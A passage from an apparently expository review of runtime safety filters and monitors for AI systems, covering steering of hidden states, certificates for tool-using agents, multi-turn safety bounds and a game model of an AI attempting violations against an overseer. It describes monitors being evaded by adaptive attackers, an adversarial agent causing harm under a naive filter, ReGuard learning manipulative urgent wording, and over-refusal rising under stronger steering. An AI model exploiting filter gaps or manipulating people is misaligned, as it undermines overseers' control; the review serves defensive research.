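In the test most relevant to human oversight, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. Without advice, the driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs and failed in 54.7%. When ReGuard stepped in whenever it detected danger, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs and failed in 25.4%. A second simulated driver followed only advice that seemed urgent. For this driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capital letters. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, but the driver still failed in 57.1% of runs.

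Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering direction in these runs, so they tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe. ReGuard intervened with the second driver in 72% of time steps. The simulated driver never got tired of warnings, but a real person might soon stop listening. An AI that learns which words change people's behaviour could also use them for other purposes. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that developers could misuse their framework to build manipulative systems.

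### Steering a sentence before it becomes harmful

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes internal vectors, called hidden states, that influence what it writes next. If we treat these vectors as the state of a dynamical system, we can apply reachability analysis and barrier functions to the text while the model is writing it.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) takes the vector for the latest token at the model's 20th layer as the state. A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the unsafe set as text it rates at least 50% likely to be offensive. A neural network learns V, the smallest safety margin the text will reach if nobody intervenes. When V gets too low, the paper's method, BRT-Align, tries small random changes to the vector and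 applies the one that gives the highest V.

With Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive and correctly passed 75% of the others. If 14% of responses are offensive, as they were for this model on one test set, about 61% of the alarms would be false. On average, the alarm came seven to ten tokens before the offensive text. Steering made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive responses acceptable, depending on the language model, but some steered responses stopped making sense. In one example, a question about how you would feel in someone else's position became a question about being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

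BRT-Align has no formal guarantee, because nobody has bounded the error of the learned V. Karnik and Bansal also leave the information that the language model stores about every earlier token out of the state, because it grows with the length of the text. Two texts could therefore have the same state and continue differently, a problem that learners with memory also have.

BarrierSteer, a method presented by Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, uses a similar state but learns barrier functions b_k from responses labelled safe or unsafe. A response's label applies to all its tokens, so a harmless opening counts as unsafe if the response ends badly. The unsafe set contains every vector for which at least one b_k is negative. When the barrier inequality fails for one of them, the method makes the smallest correction to the latest change in the vector that restores it, just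 as the safe monotone flow corrects learning updates. To avoid solving a program with many limits at once, Tran and colleagues merge them into a single barrier,

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κb_k).

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so all the limits hold whenever B is at least zero. The merged barrier is slightly stricter than the separate ones, by at most ln(K)/κ for K barriers, which is about 0.026 for 14 barriers and κ = 100.

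Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected change satisfies the barrier inequality and that the learned safe set is locally invariant. The proof treats this change as a velocity that the filter can choose freely. In a real language model, the next vector depends on the next token and on everything the model has stored, so the method has to check and correct again at every token. The guarantee also covers only the learned set, so it doesn't rule out harmful responses that the barriers misclassify as safe.

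On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, 14 barriers for different kinds of harm reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.86%. A single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average, and steering took only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. But attackers who adapted to the defence still succeeded in about a quarter of attempts on this model.

Raising α in the barrier inequality from 0.01 to 1 made the corrections stronger but increased the model's refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even with α = 0.01, the model solved 13% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 25% without steering. Three larger models lost at most two percentage points on the same problems.

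### A certificate for tool calls

An AI agent with access to tools can do irreversible harm in one step, for example by deleting a database. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) bound the probability of such harm during a task. They replace the agent's transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it has obtained confirmation for a change. These facts form the state, and the unsafe set contains the states in which irreversible harm has occurred. A filter lists the tool calls permitted in each state, always including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human.

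Engineers specify which states could follow each call, and logs of past tasks show how often each one did. The true probabilities may differ from the logged frequencies, so Baheri and Wei consider every set of probabilities q close enough to them. The highest possible risk with k calls left is

V_k(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′),

where a runs over the permitted calls and V is 1 in unsafe states. With a chosen confidence, this bounds the risk for every possible agent behind the filter, however it uses the transcript to choose its calls.

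"Close enough" means that the absolute differences between the probabilities and the logged frequencies add up to at most

β = √[(2/n) ln((2^m − 2)R/δ)],

where n is the number of logged cases used for that call in that state, m is the number of states that could follow, R is the number of state–call pairs with uncertain outcomes, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Suppose R = 100, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, and that a call which could cause harm never did so in 10,000 cases. Then β is 0.041, and the probability of harm could still be half of that, or 2%. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take about 4 million cases. If the risk budget is small, the filter therefore often has to forbid a potentially harmful call, even one with a good record.

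This caution is useful when the logs contain no accidents. In a test with a simulated file system, the logs came from an agent that never took a harmful route. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact calculated a risk of zero, and an adversarial agent running under that filter caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats a call that never appears in the logs as if it could lead to any state on the engineers' list. It blocked the harmful routes while forbidding only 4.2% of state–call pairs. But the guarantee no longer holds if the engineers leave a possible outcome off the list.

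They tested the same filter with a scripted agent and three small language models, each at two settings. Without the filter, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of 1,050 runs ended in harm, which puts the average risk below 0.29% at 95% confidence. For one model, the filter also raised the share of completed tasks from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a blocked call the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

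The certificate assumes that stopping is always safe, which is plausible for file operations but not for a moving car. It also assumes that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the past that affects the next state. Overseers who learn can break this assumption. Suppose a person confirms 50% of requests in the logs, but 60% after months of good experience. The probabilities of confirming and not confirming each shift by 0.1, so the total difference is η = 0.2. Baheri and Wei allow for this dependence on history by adding up to Tη/2 to the risk over T calls. For ten calls this is 1, so the general formula no longer rules out any level of risk. Recalculating V with the wider range of probabilities may give a better bound, but the designer still has to know in advance how far people's habits could change.

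### How safety adds up over a conversation

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a whole conversation stays safe. The state is a numerical summary of the dialogue, and a detector based mainly on keywords defines the unsafe set. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, then all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this bound is about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. To guarantee 90% over twenty turns, each turn would have to be safe with probability about 99.5%.

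To get better bounds, Liu and colleagues group similar dialogues into clusters and treat turns within a cluster separately from moves between clusters. Suppose a conversation has 17 turns within clusters, each 98% likely to be safe, and three riskier moves between clusters, each 70% likely to be safe. The bound for the whole conversation is then 24%, whereas using 90% for every turn would give 12%.

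For GPT-4o, the reported bound is 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. For LLaMA-2-7B, it falls from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after twenty. In the hardest tests, 78% of GPT-4o conversations stayed safe for five turns and 62% for ten. These tests don't confirm the guarantee, because it formally covers only users whose messages differ from a reference message by a few characters.

Part of the reported improvement can't be right. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, p is the worst-case probability that a turn is safe, and β is a lower bound on the probability that a turn is safe and also preserves most of the safety margin. They state that the bound improves from p^k to β^k when β is larger than p, but every turn that counts towards β is safe, so β can't be larger than p. Their estimates for LLaMA-2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, so the difference must come from how they estimated them. Their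 final formula also multiplies the cluster bound by extra factors of β, which can't raise it, yet they report 0.36 for the final bound and 0.34 for clusters alone. The simple product p^k depends on fewer steps, and for GPT-4o it gives 0.44 for five turns and 0.20 for ten.

### Filters with a wrong model of the world

The accuracy of its predictions limits how well a filter that looks ahead can work. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, study robots that predict the future with a neural network trained on camera images. The state is the network's compressed description of the scene, and a classifier trained on labelled failures defines the unsafe set. After every step, the filter compares its prediction with the description it infers from the new images. It then uses the lowest V among all states within a certain distance of its next prediction, and widens that distance when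 recent predictions have been poor.

In a simulated example, a car enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. An earlier filter relied on disagreement among several models, but their predictions were all wrong in the same way, so the filter didn't intervene and the car crashed. Learned filters have the same weakness when other learners change their behaviour. Cao and Bansal's filter measured the prediction error directly and steered the car away in time.

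They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images reached the model late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of three alternatives.

Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the distance that the filter allows for. With the settings they used on the robot, a run of 100 steps takes less than seven seconds, and the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds this distance in at most 62% of those steps. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee, and it can adapt only after a prediction has failed.

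An AI could apply the same idea to its overseers by comparing their actual responses with the ones it expected. It would still be unprepared the first time a warning was ignored.

### When the AI and the people keep learning

In all these experiments, the researchers finished training the AI before the test, and any people were simulated or absent. A guarantee for the whole joint learning path would also have to survive retraining and changes in people's habits:

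| Method | If developers retrain the AI | If people change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | The guardrail still works with the new model, because it reads text and has its own network. | It may need training with a new simulation of people. |
| Karnik and Bansal; Tran and colleagues | V or the barriers may need retraining, because the hidden states change. | New kinds of request may differ from the training data. |
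| Baheri and Wei | The certificate stays valid if the tools, permissions, environment, state description and definition of harm stay the same. | It stays valid only if the change is within a limit set in advance. |
| Liu and colleagues | The probabilities need new estimates. | It covers only changes of a few characters in each message. |
| Cao and Bansal | The filter works with a new task policy, but the error bound assumes runs like those used for calibration. | It becomes more cautious once its predictions fail. |

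Methods that work at the AI's interface with the world are the most robust to retraining. But retraining an AI behind an imperfect filter can favour harmful actions that the filter misses, since these are the only harmful actions that can still earn a reward.

To see how two learners respond to an imperfect filter, suppose we add one to the inspection example that blocks 56% of attempted violations, a figure borrowed from ReGuard's monitor for illustration. A blocked attempt gives the AI a payoff of 0 and leaves the overseer nothing to catch. If y is now the rate of attempts, an attempt raises the AI's payoff by 0.44(1 − 5x) on average, and checking raises the overseer's by 4.4y − 1. At equilibrium, the overseer still checks 20% of rounds, but the AI attempts a violation in 22.7% of rounds instead of 10%. Since 44% of attempts get through, there is still an actual violation in 10% of rounds.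 The filter doesn't lower the average violation rate, because the overseer responds only to violations that get through and so tolerates more attempts.

The filter does lower the peak in actual violations. On the path that starts at x = 0.01 and y = 0.1, the peak falls from 39% without the filter to about 26% with it, which is below the 30% limit. But attempted violations climb to about 60%, so switching the filter off at that point would immediately lead to violations in about 60% of rounds.

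If a filter blocks more than 90% of attempts, checking is never worthwhile, so the overseer gradually stops and the AI ends up attempting a violation in almost every round. With a filter that blocks 95%, violations settle at about 5% of rounds, which is well within the limit, but the filter is now the only protection.

### Specifying failure

All these methods need somebody to define the unsafe set. For a collision or an overspent budget this is easy, but many of the harms that people care about in conversations are harder to describe. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to specify them:

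| Source of the rule | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Designers write rules for everyone. | A list of forbidden kinds of output | The rules may leave out some harms. |
| The AI uses common sense. | Metal doesn't belong in a microwave. | The AI's judgement may be wrong. |
| A person tells the AI. | "I have a severe allergy." | Harm may come before the person mentions it. |
| The AI infers a need from behaviour. | A topic seems to distress the user. | The AI needs time to notice, and may misread the signs. |

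For common sense, they give a few GPT-4 examples, which they call anecdotal. GPT-4 identified the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave. When they showed it a conversation about making popcorn, its response included warnings that the bowl might be unsuitable, that steam could build up and that four minutes might be too long. These are reasonable concerns, but if every possible hazard counts as failure, hardly any cooking advice will be in the safe set.

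The definition of failure may also change during an interaction. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy halfway through a recipe that contains nuts. The current state was safe under the old definition, but it may lie outside the new safe set, and if the user has already tasted the food, no later action can undo that. A filter that guarantees safety under one definition doesn't guarantee a safe transition to another. Pandya and colleagues list the fixed definition of failure as a limitation of ReGuard.

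Even so, there is a good case for supervising whole interactions. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that harm in education, therapy and care often builds up gradually. A tutor may drift towards explanations that are too advanced for the student, or a mental-health assistant may miss warning signs spread over several messages. Each reply could pass if checked on its own. They therefore propose keeping the whole interaction inside a permitted region, an idea borrowed from robotics.

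In Ramnauth and colleagues' system, a second model monitors the conversation and can block a reply, request a new one or change the direction of the interaction. They have used versions of it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools. They say it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the system can't determine the state of the interaction with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into precise criteria. They also see a trade-off between how many harms a guardrail covers and how strictly it enforces its limits. Baheri and Wei's certificate is strict because a few yes-or-no facts can describe a deleted file, but nobody has a comparable description of a conversation that is slowly making a child more anxious.
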